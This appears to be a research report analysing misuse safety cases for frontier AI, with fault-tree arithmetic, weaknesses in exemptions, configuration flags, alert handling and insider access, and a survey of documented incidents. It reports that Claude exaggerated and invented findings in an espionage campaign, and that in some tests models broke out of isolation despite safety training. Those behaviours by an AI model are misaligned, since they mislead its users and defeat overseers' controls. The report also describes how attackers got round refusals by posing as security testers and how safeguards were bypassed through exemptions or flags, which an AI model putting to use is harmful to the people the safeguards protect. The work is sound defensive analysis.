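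Harm can also occur when the argument is sound, because C0 allows some risk. An uplift of 0.08 successes per year would mean about one extra success every 12 or 13 years.

Barrett and colleagues also distinguish false claims from unsupported ones. A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. A claim is false if a defeater establishes its opposite, and unsupported if a defeater only raises a doubt that nobody can resolve. When a claim is unsupported, so is every claim above it, including the top-level claim.

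Some events belong in both trees. If an engineer accidentally leaves a classifier off, that contradicts C3 and also makes it easier for an attacker to succeed. A weak red team belongs only in the argument's tree, so an analyst who drew only the system's fault tree would miss it.

### Are novices the only relevant attackers?

The evidence for C1 is expert assessment of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. The summary of the case mentions novices in C1, but the full version refers only to a pathway. The rest of the argument still assumes novices, including in its treatment of their budget and patience and its comparison with the red team.

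This was a reasonable starting point for biological weapons in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several major developers added safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop weapons.

It fits later models less well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the companies' definitions and finds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower biological thresholds concern people with some technical expertise, which Anthropic illustrates with an undergraduate science degree. Both companies' higher thresholds involve expert-level help or autonomous capability. For misuse in general, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which contains a minimum standard proposed by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites cases of terrorist groups using models in their operations and states using them for cyberattacks.

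Such cases mean that a developer needs evidence to justify leaving skilled attackers out. C1 may still be true for a particular model and pathway, since a state may gain little from an assistant that would greatly help a beginner.

If C1 fails, other parts of the case fail with it. The hypothetical developer buys black-market jailbreaks when they cost no more than a novice might pay, so a group with $300,000 could outbid it. Expert red teamers may be better than novices but no better than a state's hackers, and the distribution of patience would be wrong for people who do this full-time. The developer would have to repeat most of the analysis for the new attacker.

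### Are the tested safeguards a conservative proxy?

The evaluation is conservative if the safeguards it tests are no stronger than those real users face. The hypothetical developer offers one piece of evidence for this, that only the timing of patches differs. In deployment, it retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on jailbreaks it has found. In the test, it does so every 24 hours or after a red teamer fulfils three requests, whichever comes first.

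The developer adds the extra patches because a red teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the entire list of requests in an afternoon, while experts judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. If the experts are right, a real attacker also gets only three useful answers before the next patch, so the extra patches don't make the tested safeguards stronger than the deployed ones, though they may appear to.

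But answers remain useful after a jailbreak is patched, so an attacker who expects one to stop working tomorrow has good reason to ask 30 questions today and use the answers over the next two months. The counterargument is that novices often don't know what to ask until something goes wrong, so they can't collect all the help in advance. That is plausible for laboratory work, but the developer would need to test it, because the patching schedule depends on it.

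The developer could also learn about jailbreaks differently in the test than in deployment. During the test, it grades the red team's answers, so it knows when a request has succeeded. In deployment, it can patch only the jailbreaks that its classifiers detect or that it learns about from the bounty programme or the internet. If it uses the graded answers to patch jailbreaks during the test, patching will look faster than it would be in deployment.

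A real developer would probably have more differences to explain. For example, Anthropic's public challenge didn't test the classifiers the company later deployed. A test from ordinary accounts would also leave out exempted users, as in the worked example, so the proxy claim would be false for those users even if the developer had matched everything else.

### Are red teamers at least as able as attackers?

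The case has more evidence for this claim than for the other three. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus for success. It drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them owns shares in the company, since a shareholder would have a reason to fail. They have at least the information and resources a novice would have, may attempt the easiest requests first, and can resubmit answers until one scores well enough. Members of the public can also take part through a bounty programme, which pays only for fulfilled requests.

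These arrangements are sensible, but the claim is only that red teamers are more competent on average than individual novices. After release, the developer faces everyone looking for a jailbreak, and one person's discovery can help all the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each searcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of finding a universal jailbreak. A red team of 20 would have a 2% chance of finding one in a month, while 5,000 members of the public would have a 99% chance. Even a red team twice as skilled as the public could miss a jailbreak that the public finds.

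Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem, so their red team keeps working after release and searches the internet and black markets for other people's jailbreaks. This helps with jailbreaks that someone posts or sells, but not with one that a small group keeps to itself.

### Will the developer follow its procedures?

This claim has the weakest support. The developer cites its own policy as evidence that it will correct a dangerous deployment within a month. For C3, it again cites its policies and adds that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. That leaves out people inside the company, who could leave a classifier off by mistake or delay an expensive correction.

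The argument also has a gap. C2 holds only if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies. C3 covers the safeguards, and part of C2 covers the one-month correction, but no claim states that the developer will keep running the evaluations meant to reveal the danger. If the red team loses its funding in the second year, the developer could keep every safeguard running and never learn that it needed to correct anything. A lapse in evaluations is therefore a twelfth basic event, and a hidden single point of failure in the argument.

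Barrett and colleagues discuss a similar claim in the cyber case, that the developer would take its model offline within a day if the safety case stopped being true. Someone assessing this claim has to predict whether executives would really accept the losses. To quantify such doubts, the researchers asked 50 copies of a small language model to play different experts. The panel gave the objection about developers' incentives a 67% probability of holding up. This figure deserves little weight, because the panel gave seven of the eight objections it considered between 62% and 73%, which suggests that it barely distinguished between them.

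Developers can get better evidence by practising their response before release, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. If a company restricted access within a week in each of three unannounced drills, that is a reason to believe it could do so again. A drill can't show what the company would do when restricting access would mean losing customers, but past incidents might.

### Looking for defeaters

Barrett and colleagues worry that people who write a safety case for their own product will reason less soundly because they want the case to succeed. They recommend that the team first look for flaws in its own argument, then ask colleagues who didn't work on it, and then ask outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

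They also provide a checklist. It was meant for the cyber case, but several of its questions fit the misuse case:

- **Circularity:** does any claim rely on what it is supposed to prove? Citing a policy as evidence that people will follow it comes close.
- **Equivocation:** do key terms keep the same meaning? "Novice" has to mean the same person in C1, in the uplift model and in the comparison with the red team.
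- **Unknown users:** has the developer considered insiders and organised groups?
- **Dependence on other systems:** could a failure elsewhere, such as in an identity-checking service, undermine several claims?

A checklist is useful because somebody has to write down an answer that a reviewer can dispute, but it can't show that a claim is true.

### Google DeepMind's version

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to build misuse safety cases. If tests show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the company can base its case on that. Otherwise it has to base the case on its safeguards, which include refusal training, monitoring, restricted access and security for the model's weights.

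Clymer and colleagues concentrate on safeguards around an assistant that users reach through the developer's service. Shah and colleagues also consider attackers who steal the weights or who weaken the model's refusals by training it further through a customer fine-tuning service. An analyst who began with Shah and colleagues' list would be less likely to leave theft out of the fault tree.

They give less guidance on how to infer risk from test results. Red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but they say more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk. The uplift model is one attempt to do this, with all the uncertainty described above. They also recommend combining detection methods because these have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", but note that current research hasn't quantified the benefit.

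Their red-teaming procedure is the more useful contribution here. The team starts from the safety case, identifies its key assumptions and looks for situations where they fail. In fault tree terms, it works through the argument's one-member cut sets. A team with these instructions could ask whether anyone bypasses the classifier, whereas the red team in the example case only tries to get requests answered. Shah and colleagues would also give testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser settings, to compensate for attackers who put in more effort.

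### The criticism from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers first identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm. They then try to remove each hazard or reduce its risk, record what they did in a hazard log, and keep the log up to date until the system goes out of service. The safety case reports on all this work.

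They say AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. By contrast, aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and a successful test flight is only one part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end of development can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

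The criticism is mainly of earlier, more general proposals, and the misuse case answers part of it by requiring testing throughout the deployment and specifying what the developer must do when the results get worse. But it covers little of the decision-making during development. For example, it discusses whether to remove dangerous material from the training data only in an appendix.

The criticism applies most strongly to C1. The developer has to show that one pathway is the only one that matters, and the case leaves this to unnamed experts with no set method for finding the others. A hazard log wouldn't guarantee that the experts found every pathway, but it would record which ones they considered and why they dismissed them. In the worked example, a log that covered the whole service might well have included exemptions.

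Established practice also sets a different standard from C0. Under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under C0, it can stop once the risk is below T. A developer whose risk is already below T, but who could halve it with a week's work, would have to do so only under the British principle.

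Feakins and colleagues' own example is less convincing than their criticism. It covers only two hazards, deceptive models and weapons-related capabilities, and doesn't show how a developer would search for others. For weapons, they suggest training the model with human feedback and then reducing the remaining risk with another training method. The example doesn't test whether the second method catches what the first misses.

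### What developers now have to document

OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks requires something close to a safety case. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the framework, the company compiles a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, maps each one to the safeguards against it and describes how well those safeguards work. An internal group then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. This report would give an analyst much of the information needed to draw a fault tree, but it would not show how the safeguards depend on each other.

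The group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, which exposes a weakness in any claim about uplift. *AI Security Leaderboard* found that safeguards vary greatly between companies, so an attacker whom one model refuses could try another. Using the invented figures above, suppose a rival releases an equally capable assistant without safeguards, and the existing risk rises from 0.02 to 0.40 successes per year. The first developer's uplift falls to zero, so C0 would be true even though the world had become more dangerous. The uplift would still be zero if that developer removed all its safeguards.

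OpenAI's framework has a separate rule for this case. If a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI commits to keeping its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

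## When administrative safeguards dominate

A misuse safety case has to assume that the developer's staff will follow their procedures, and this assumption has the least evidence behind it. A fault tree can show how much it matters, because the tree includes the probability of a mistaken approval or an unread alert alongside the probabilities of software failures. In some stacks, such mistakes account for most of the risk even though the classifiers are good.

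Searches of the research literature found no published fault tree that ranks a developer's administrative misuse safeguards against its technical ones. Among the nearest work, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines fault tree analysis but builds its estimates from the attacker's side, using the number of attackers, how often each one tries and the chance of success at each stage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which concerns people losing control of AI systems, discusses fault trees but does not use them, for methodological reasons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of reliability engineering and hazard analysis for the most advanced AI as "comparatively limited". The case that administrative safeguards dominate therefore rests on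 reasoning, invented numbers and evidence on human error from other industries.

### The argument and its condition

The argument has four steps:

1. The chance that several technical layers all fail is small, because their failure rates multiply.
2. Some procedures control several layers at once.
3. People and organisations make mistakes at rates that are hard to push very low.
4. Developers test procedures less often than classifiers, so a procedure can stop working without anyone noticing.

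Suppose that a procedure can defeat the whole stack by itself and fails with probability x. Call the combined probability of all the other routes r. If the two are independent, the probability of the top event is:

Q = x + (1 − x)r

Perfecting the procedure would lower Q by x(1 − r), and closing every other route would lower it by r(1 − x). The first reduction is larger exactly when x is greater than r, meaning that the procedure's failure probability exceeds that of all the other routes combined.

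In the worked example, a wrongly granted exemption (X) has a probability of 0.005 and the other routes have a combined probability of 0.00417, so exemptions narrowly dominate. If exemptions were wrongly granted in four campaigns per thousand instead of five, the other routes would together be more likely.

A procedure meets the condition more easily when the rest of the stack is better. Suppose the developer adds a fourth layer that fails one time in ten and that an exemption also switches off. The probability of the top event falls from 0.00915 to 0.00542, a worthwhile reduction of 41%, but X's share of the risk rises from 54% to 92%. A fifth layer of the same kind would remove only 7% of the remaining risk. The risk stays above 0.005 however many such layers the developer adds, because a mistaken exemption bypasses them all.

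### How well each step holds up

The multiplication in the first step assumes that the technical layers fail independently, which there is good reason to doubt for layers built on similar language models. The table adds the shared blind spot (K), with its invented probability of 0.01, and assumes that the fourth layer has it too.

| Stack | All other routes (r) | Top event (Q) | Share removed with X |
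|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 0.0042 | 0.0092 | 54% |
| Three layers, shared blind spot | 0.0091 | 0.0141 | 35% |
| Four layers | 0.0004 | 0.0054 | 92% |
| Four layers, shared blind spot | 0.0054 | 0.0104 | 48% |

With the blind spot, exemptions don't meet the condition even in the four-layer stack, so the 92% figure depends on the new layer failing independently. A developer that has never measured how often its layers fail together can't tell which row applies to it.

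Developers can also design procedures so that they don't control every layer. Anthropic describes "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions" and continues to monitor the users who have them. In the worked example, leaving monitoring on for exempt organisations lowers X's share from 54% to 25%, but only to 52% if monitoring misses 90% of misuse by exempt users.

Software can have higher error rates than people. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) analyses an industrial process that people and an AI system run together, and puts the probability of a sensor failure at between 10.5% and 21.5%. Its calculations suggest that human participation does a lot to compensate for failures of the AI system. Those figures come from process plants and have no direct bearing on misuse, but the objection is sound. The argument still holds because it doesn't depend on people being less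 reliable than classifiers. X ranks first in the worked example because no other safeguard catches the mistake.

Only indirect evidence supports the claim that procedures get less testing. The AI Security Institute, which tests many developers' safeguards, defines misuse safeguards as "technical interventions", which excludes the approval of exemptions. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that developers evaluate mitigations both individually and as integrated systems. Anthropic also reports outside audits of its security controls and red-team exercises that simulated attacks to find oversights. Developers therefore do examine their procedures, but auditors typically check whether a control exists and whether staff follow it. A procedure can pass both checks and still let through one forger in twenty.

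### The joint share of people and procedures

The condition applies to a single procedure. To compare administrative failures as a group with technical ones, the analyst has to remove each group as a whole, because the shares of individual failures don't sum to the group's share.

Three events in the worked example are failures of people or procedure: the wrongly granted exemption (X), the configuration change that leaves the classifier off (G) and the alert that nobody acts on (R). Without them, the user succeeds only if vetting admits them, they evade the classifier and monitoring misses them, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.002. Removing X, G and R together therefore cuts the risk by 78%. Removing the two technical events, F and M, cuts it by 40%. (The two figures overlap because some routes need a failure of each kind, such as evading the classifier and then benefiting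 from an ignored alert.)

The 78% figure mostly reflects one procedure, since exemptions alone account for 54 of the 78 percentage points. It also depends on treating vetting (V) as neither administrative nor technical, because vetting mixes automated checks with staff decisions. If V were counted as administrative, perfect administration would remove all of the risk, since every route needs either V or X.

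The order reverses when the tree includes the shared blind spot, K, and counts it as a technical failure. Removing X, G and R then cuts the risk by 50%, while removing F, M and K cuts it by 61%. The worked example can't settle whether people or software are the bigger problem for real developers. It does show that the answer depends mainly on the error rate for exemptions and the rate at which the technical layers fail together, and nobody has published either number.

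### Human reliability analysis

The nuclear industry has spent decades on human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes, because a reactor's fault tree includes operator errors as well as valve failures. Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* sets out ways to identify possible errors and quantify them. It is also meant to help readers recognise equipment, policies and written procedures that make errors likely. This may be more useful to an AI developer, who can fix a confusing approval form without knowing exactly how often it causes errors.

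A simpler method, SPAR-H, starts from two base rates. According to *SPAR-H*, a reference page that takes its figures from the US nuclear regulator's guidance document NUREG/CR-6883, these are:

- 1 in 100 for diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do about it;
- 1 in 1,000 for action, which means carrying out a known procedure correctly.

The analyst then adjusts the base rate for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedure quality, equipment design, fitness for duty and the way the organisation works. Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory explain that each condition has a multiplier that depends on its level, typically normal, degraded or severely degraded performance. Some conditions also have a level that lowers the error rate, for example when operators are highly experienced.

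A guide that the NRC wrote for its own risk analysts adds two steps. The analyst accounts for dependence, because somebody who has just made one mistake may be more likely to make another, and then applies a minimum error probability. Without that minimum, an analyst could multiply enough favourable conditions together to conclude that a well-trained operator almost never errs. The minimum is a convention and doesn't prove that people can't do better, but it shows that nuclear analysts distrust very low estimates of human error even in an industry with extensive training.

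Granting an exemption involves both kinds of task. The reviewer has to judge whether the organisation is what it claims to be and then enter the right account with the right permissions. Suppose that one malicious user in ten seeks an exemption (an invented figure). With the base rates, the probability of X is about 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.001) = 0.0011, and exemptions account for 21% of the risk. Now suppose that vague criteria and a long queue make errors of judgement five times as common (also invented). The probability rises to 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.001) = 0.0051, and the share to 55%. The technology is the same in both cases, so whether exemptions dominate depends on how much time the reviewers have and how clear their instructions are.

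Even the higher figure may be too low. SPAR-H describes operators who deal with equipment, whereas a reviewer of exemptions sometimes faces an applicant who is trying to cause the error being estimated, for example by forging paperwork. The nuclear base rates are probably a fair starting point for slips in a configuration file but too low for vetting.

### The hierarchy of controls

The hierarchy of controls used in workplace safety ranks protective measures from most to least dependable. Eliminating the hazard comes first, followed by substituting something less dangerous. Next are engineering controls, such as a guard around a blade, then administrative controls, such as training, permits and warning signs, and finally personal protective equipment. Administrative controls rank below engineering controls because they work only if people follow them, whereas a guard protects even a tired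 worker who has forgotten the training.

The ranking transfers fairly well to AI misuse. Using a model that lacks the dangerous ability is elimination, and passing a risky request to a weaker model is substitution. Classifiers are engineering controls, and the rules for exempting people from them are administrative controls. But a classifier is a poorer engineering control than a blade guard because people look for ways around it, so it is less certain than the ranking suggests that classifiers work better than administrative controls.

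A stronger reply from defenders of administrative safeguards is that only people can handle cases nobody foresaw. A classifier learns from examples of prohibited use, but a person reading an account's history might notice that a company claiming to make vaccines never asks about anything a vaccine maker would need, even if each question is harmless by itself. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives a statistical version of this argument, in which a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70% together miss only 6%, provided their errors are unrelated. The paper cites clinical studies in which giving doctors AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

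*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) contains a fault tree with the same arrangement. The top event is that a patient gets the wrong treatment, and an AND gate requires both that the AI system gives a wrong output and that the human decision-makers fail to notice. According to the paper, a hospital could in principle put all its quality checks on the human decision and make sure that people recognise every error in the output. That would be hard to achieve, given the base rates for diagnosis in nuclear plants.

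The hierarchy and the reply are compatible because they concern people in different positions in the tree. The doctor sits under an AND gate, so the patient comes to harm only if the doctor and the software are both wrong. The person who grants exemptions effectively sits under an OR gate, because that person's mistake is enough whatever the software does. Whether a reviewer with a given error rate adds or removes protection therefore depends on their position. This suggests that developers should let any trained member of staff tighten restrictions on an account, but require a second person or an automatic check to loosen them.

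### Exemptions

A reviewer can approve an organisation that doesn't exist, or a real one with a malicious employee. An exemption that was justified when staff granted it can also be unsafe a year later, if the project has ended and a former employee still has the key. In the worked example, any of these failures defeats all three layers, or only vetting and the classifier if monitoring continues.

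Under its own ASL-3 standard, Anthropic can't rely on careful selection alone when it shares a model version with reduced safeguards. It must demonstrate that other controls give an equivalent level of assurance. The standard lists vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response plans as possible substitutes.

Anthropic's strictest approval procedure protects its model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic describes this procedure only for weights, but it would also suit exemptions, which can remove nearly as much protection as access to the weights.

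A second approver has to check independently, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that reviewers also need enough information and a practical ability to refuse. In the worked example, a second approver who catches nine in ten mistakes cuts the total risk by 49%, but by only 24% if they sign without looking half the time. One remedy is to have the second approver contact the organisation using contact details they found themselves, without seeing the first approver's conclusion.

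Expiry dates take little effort to add and limit the damage from old exemptions, but they protect less against deliberate fraud. Anthropic expects an attacker to need weeks or months of help, so a 90-day exemption could cover a whole campaign. Limiting the exemption's scope would help more. For example, a laboratory that studies one family of viruses doesn't need an exemption that covers all of biology.

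The developer can test the process by submitting applications from invented organisations. This works well for finding weaknesses but is poorly suited to measuring small error rates. If reviewers reject all of 20 fake applications, the developer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. Showing that it is below 0.5% would take about 600 fake applications without a single approval, and the reviewers would surely have noticed the test by then. A developer can run thousands of attacks against a classifier in an afternoon. This is one reason why there is weaker evidence about how well procedures work than about classifiers, even at a company that takes procedures seriously.

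### Configuration changes

An engineer might turn a classifier off to investigate a fault and forget to turn it back on, or update it on one cloud platform but not another. Either mistake defeats the classifier, and it can also defeat monitoring if the classifier's settings are in the same file as the exemption list or the alert threshold.

Anthropic tightened its control of code changes as part of ASL-3. For repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, it requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change and a named team that owns the critical parts. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. These measures make a bad change less likely, but the chance that an attacker finds the classifier off also depends on how long a mistake goes uncorrected.

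Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures from hidden ones. MIRI's essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* gives the example of a driver who notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover that the spare is flat until it is needed. A classifier that has stopped running is a hidden failure because ordinary users still get their answers, perhaps with fewer refusals, and nobody complains.

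A hidden failure lasts, on average, for half the interval between checks. Suppose that engineers accidentally leave the classifier off twice a year (an invented figure). Different checking intervals then give very different amounts of time without protection:

| Interval between checks | Average time off per mistake | Share of the year without a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 15 days | 8% |
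| One day | 12 hours | 0.3% |
| Five minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.001% |

The engineers are equally likely to make the mistake in every row. An automatic check every few minutes removes almost all of its consequences, as long as the service stops answering risky requests when the check fails.

Checking that the program is running isn't enough, since it could be approving everything. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes a similar problem at banks, where a model that monitors transactions can gradually stop working properly without any outage. It recommends measuring for this, and possibly keeping the old fixed rules as a fallback. For misuse safeguards, the equivalent is a set of test accounts that regularly send requests the classifier should block. The developer needs such accounts on every platform and at every level of access, because a test from an ordinary account can't reveal a fault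 that affects only vetted customers.

### Alert handling

When monitoring flags an account, several things still have to go right. The NRC's newer method for human reliability, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a human action into five functions, and an alert can fail at any of them:

- **detection:** nobody opens the alert;
- **understanding:** the analyst takes a weapons project for coursework;
- **decision-making:** the analyst sees the danger but decides to wait for more evidence;
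- **action:** the analyst suspends the wrong account;
- **coordination between teams:** the analyst passes the case to a team that thinks somebody else has it.

Each of the five causes needs a different remedy, so "nobody acts on an alert" may be too coarse a basic event for a team that wants to fix the problem. Any one of them defeats just the monitoring layer, but that is often the only layer left once an attacker has a working jailbreak or an exemption.

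False alarms make every one of these errors more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has a million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and that monitoring flags 80% of the malicious accounts and one in a thousand of the others. Analysts then receive 80 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 93% of the time, and even a conscientious analyst would find it hard not to start dismissing alerts too readily.

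The most effective change is to have a serious alert automatically tighten the restrictions on an account until a person clears it, so that an attacker no longer benefits when nobody reads the alert. Most flagged accounts belong to legitimate users, so the automatic step should probably be a partial restriction instead of a ban.

Alert handling is also much easier to test than exemptions. The developer can have test accounts imitate misuse, without telling the analysts, and record how long the analysts take to respond. A few drills are informative because the error rate in question is fairly high. If analysts respond correctly in 29 drills out of 29, the developer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one alert in ten.

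### Vetting decisions

Vetting fails when a malicious applicant uses a false or stolen identity, or has a clean record. For ordinary accounts, the classifier and monitoring still apply after vetting fails, which is why the system in the worked example can tolerate a vetting process that admits half of all malicious users.

But in special access programmes, developers use vetting to decide who gets a version with weaker safeguards, as OpenAI does with Daybreak Blue. One decision then loosens several layers, and a mistake resembles X more than V. An analyst should give each level of access its own vetting event, because a single average error rate would hide the few decisions that matter most.

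An easy way to get a rough error rate without fake applications is to have two reviewers independently decide the same real ones. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 6 applications out of 100, their average error rate is at least 3%. It could be much higher, because a good forgery would fool them both and produce no disagreement.

Developers can also grant access in stages rather than relying on one decision. New members of an access programme could begin with a narrow set of permissions and get more only after their use has matched their stated purpose. This gives the developer evidence that an applicant can't easily forge, although a patient attacker could still behave well for a few months.

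### Insiders

An employee can deliberately cause any of the failures that otherwise happen by accident, which makes the fault tree's arithmetic unreliable. In the worked example, one route through the stack requires that vetting admits the user, a configuration change leaves the classifier off and nobody acts on an alert. The probability of all three happening by accident is 0.0005. But an employee who can approve accounts, change settings and close alerts could arrange all three in a day, which would make that employee a single point of failure.

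Some employees don't need to defeat the safeguards. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, without the usual safety filters, for research and testing. Staff also get new models early. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Vetting, refusals and classifiers may all be absent for someone with access to such a version, and protection then depends on who has access and whether anybody reads the logs.

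Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers theft of model weights by "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. The distinction depends on access rather than skill. An insider counts as sophisticated if they have access to systems that process the weights or can request it temporarily, and all other insiders are basic. In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments beyond what it had achieved.

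The two-party control on weights applies to these people, so the company has some protection against a group it makes no promises about. An insider acting alone, or an outsider who took over one employee's account, would have to deceive a second employee. The control is much weaker if the insider can choose which colleague approves the request, or if the team approves such requests many times a day.

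An insider could also interfere with the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks on the assurance infrastructure itself as a possible route to harm. This infrastructure includes the automatic check that a classifier is running. An engineer who can both turn off the classifier and edit the check could hide that the classifier is off, so the developer should give control of the classifier and the check to different teams.

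To assess insider risk, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report how many employees and contractors have each level of access, including to versions with reduced filters. They also ask for penetration tests in which testers play an insider, sometimes one backed by a foreign intelligence service. The number of people with access is the easiest of these to obtain, and it is useful even without an error rate. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of abusing their access (an invented figure), the annual risk is about 0.2% with 20 people and nearly 5% with 500. Reducing the number of people with access is probably quicker than improving how they are all screened, since even excellent screening can miss a foreign agent.

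Outsiders are unlikely to see most of this evidence. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to send the details to regulators in confidence, because a published account of insider controls would also help a malicious employee get around them.

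## Which safeguards failed in documented incidents

Published incidents can show whether the failures in a fault tree happen in practice. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail for a rough classification. All five come from Anthropic, which probably reflects the company's level of disclosure more than the quality of its safeguards.

| Case | Layers present | What failed | What held | Cause |
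|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude Code, 2025 | Trained refusal, monitoring, bans | Refusal; monitoring reacted late | Bans, once monitoring had raised the alarm | Mainly technical |
| Outsiders reach Mythos Preview, 2026 | Restricted access through partners and vendors | The restriction | Anthropic's core systems, as far as it knows | Both |
| Contractors' chats without biology classifiers, 2025–26 | Screening by outside vendors | Classifiers and logging were off; screening was weak | Unclear, since no known attacker tested it | Both |
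| Suspension of Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Trained refusal, classifiers | Reportedly bypassed | Withdrawal of the model | Technical, if the report was right |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's own tests, 2026 | Isolation from the internet, safety training | Isolation; training in two of three models | Training in the third model, but late | Both |

### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says it was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical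 work.

Claude's trained refusal failed first, because the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests and gave it tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic doesn't explain how the operators got their accounts or whether a real-time classifier blocked any of their requests, so outsiders can't judge how well account checks and classifiers worked.

Monitoring detected the campaign, but only after sustained activity. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed only one to four hours to scan a target, find a weakness and get inside, and another two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. The bans could limit the number of victims but couldn't help organisations whose data the group had already taken.

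The worked example only allows monitoring to catch the activity or miss it, which is too crude for this case. For a cyberattack, the basic event should be something like "monitoring doesn't stop the account before the first break-in", and by that definition monitoring failed. If the attacker had needed months of help with a weapon, the same ten-day response might have counted as a success.

The group apparently failed to get into 20 or more targets, but the safeguards shouldn't get the credit. Some of those targets may have had good defences. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Under the "No Miracles" rule, an analyst shouldn't count such errors as protection, and a more capable model would probably make fewer of them.

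### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in April 2026. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) names Apple and Goldman Sachs among them. Outsiders got in on launch day by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

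Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. It reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story.

Perfect vetting of Anthropic's partners would not have prevented this incident, because the group never applied for access. The cause was partly administrative, because a contractor misused legitimate access, and partly technical, because beyond that access the group apparently needed only the address to get in. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had affected its core systems.

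The company's Risk Report of August 2026 describes a similar case, possibly the same one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without classifiers to block dangerous biology.

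Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Those 90 minutes were less than 1% of the two-week exposure, so a faster response would have barely reduced it. Earlier detection could have prevented nearly all of it.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The same Risk Report contains the closest public match to the worked example's wrongly granted exemption. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

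The Next Web explains that a single setting, a flag meant only for internal use, switched off both the blocking and the logging for this traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of these vendors couldn't screen out even "CB-1 threat actors", people who want to make known types of chemical or biological weapons.

The flag was close to a single point of failure. An attacker also had to get a job with a vendor and persuade the model to answer, but Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have been hired for red-teaming.

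Anthropic also overlooked the gap in its previous Risk Report, which it published in February 2026 while the flag was still in force. The report listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty among the company's protections. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and has raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

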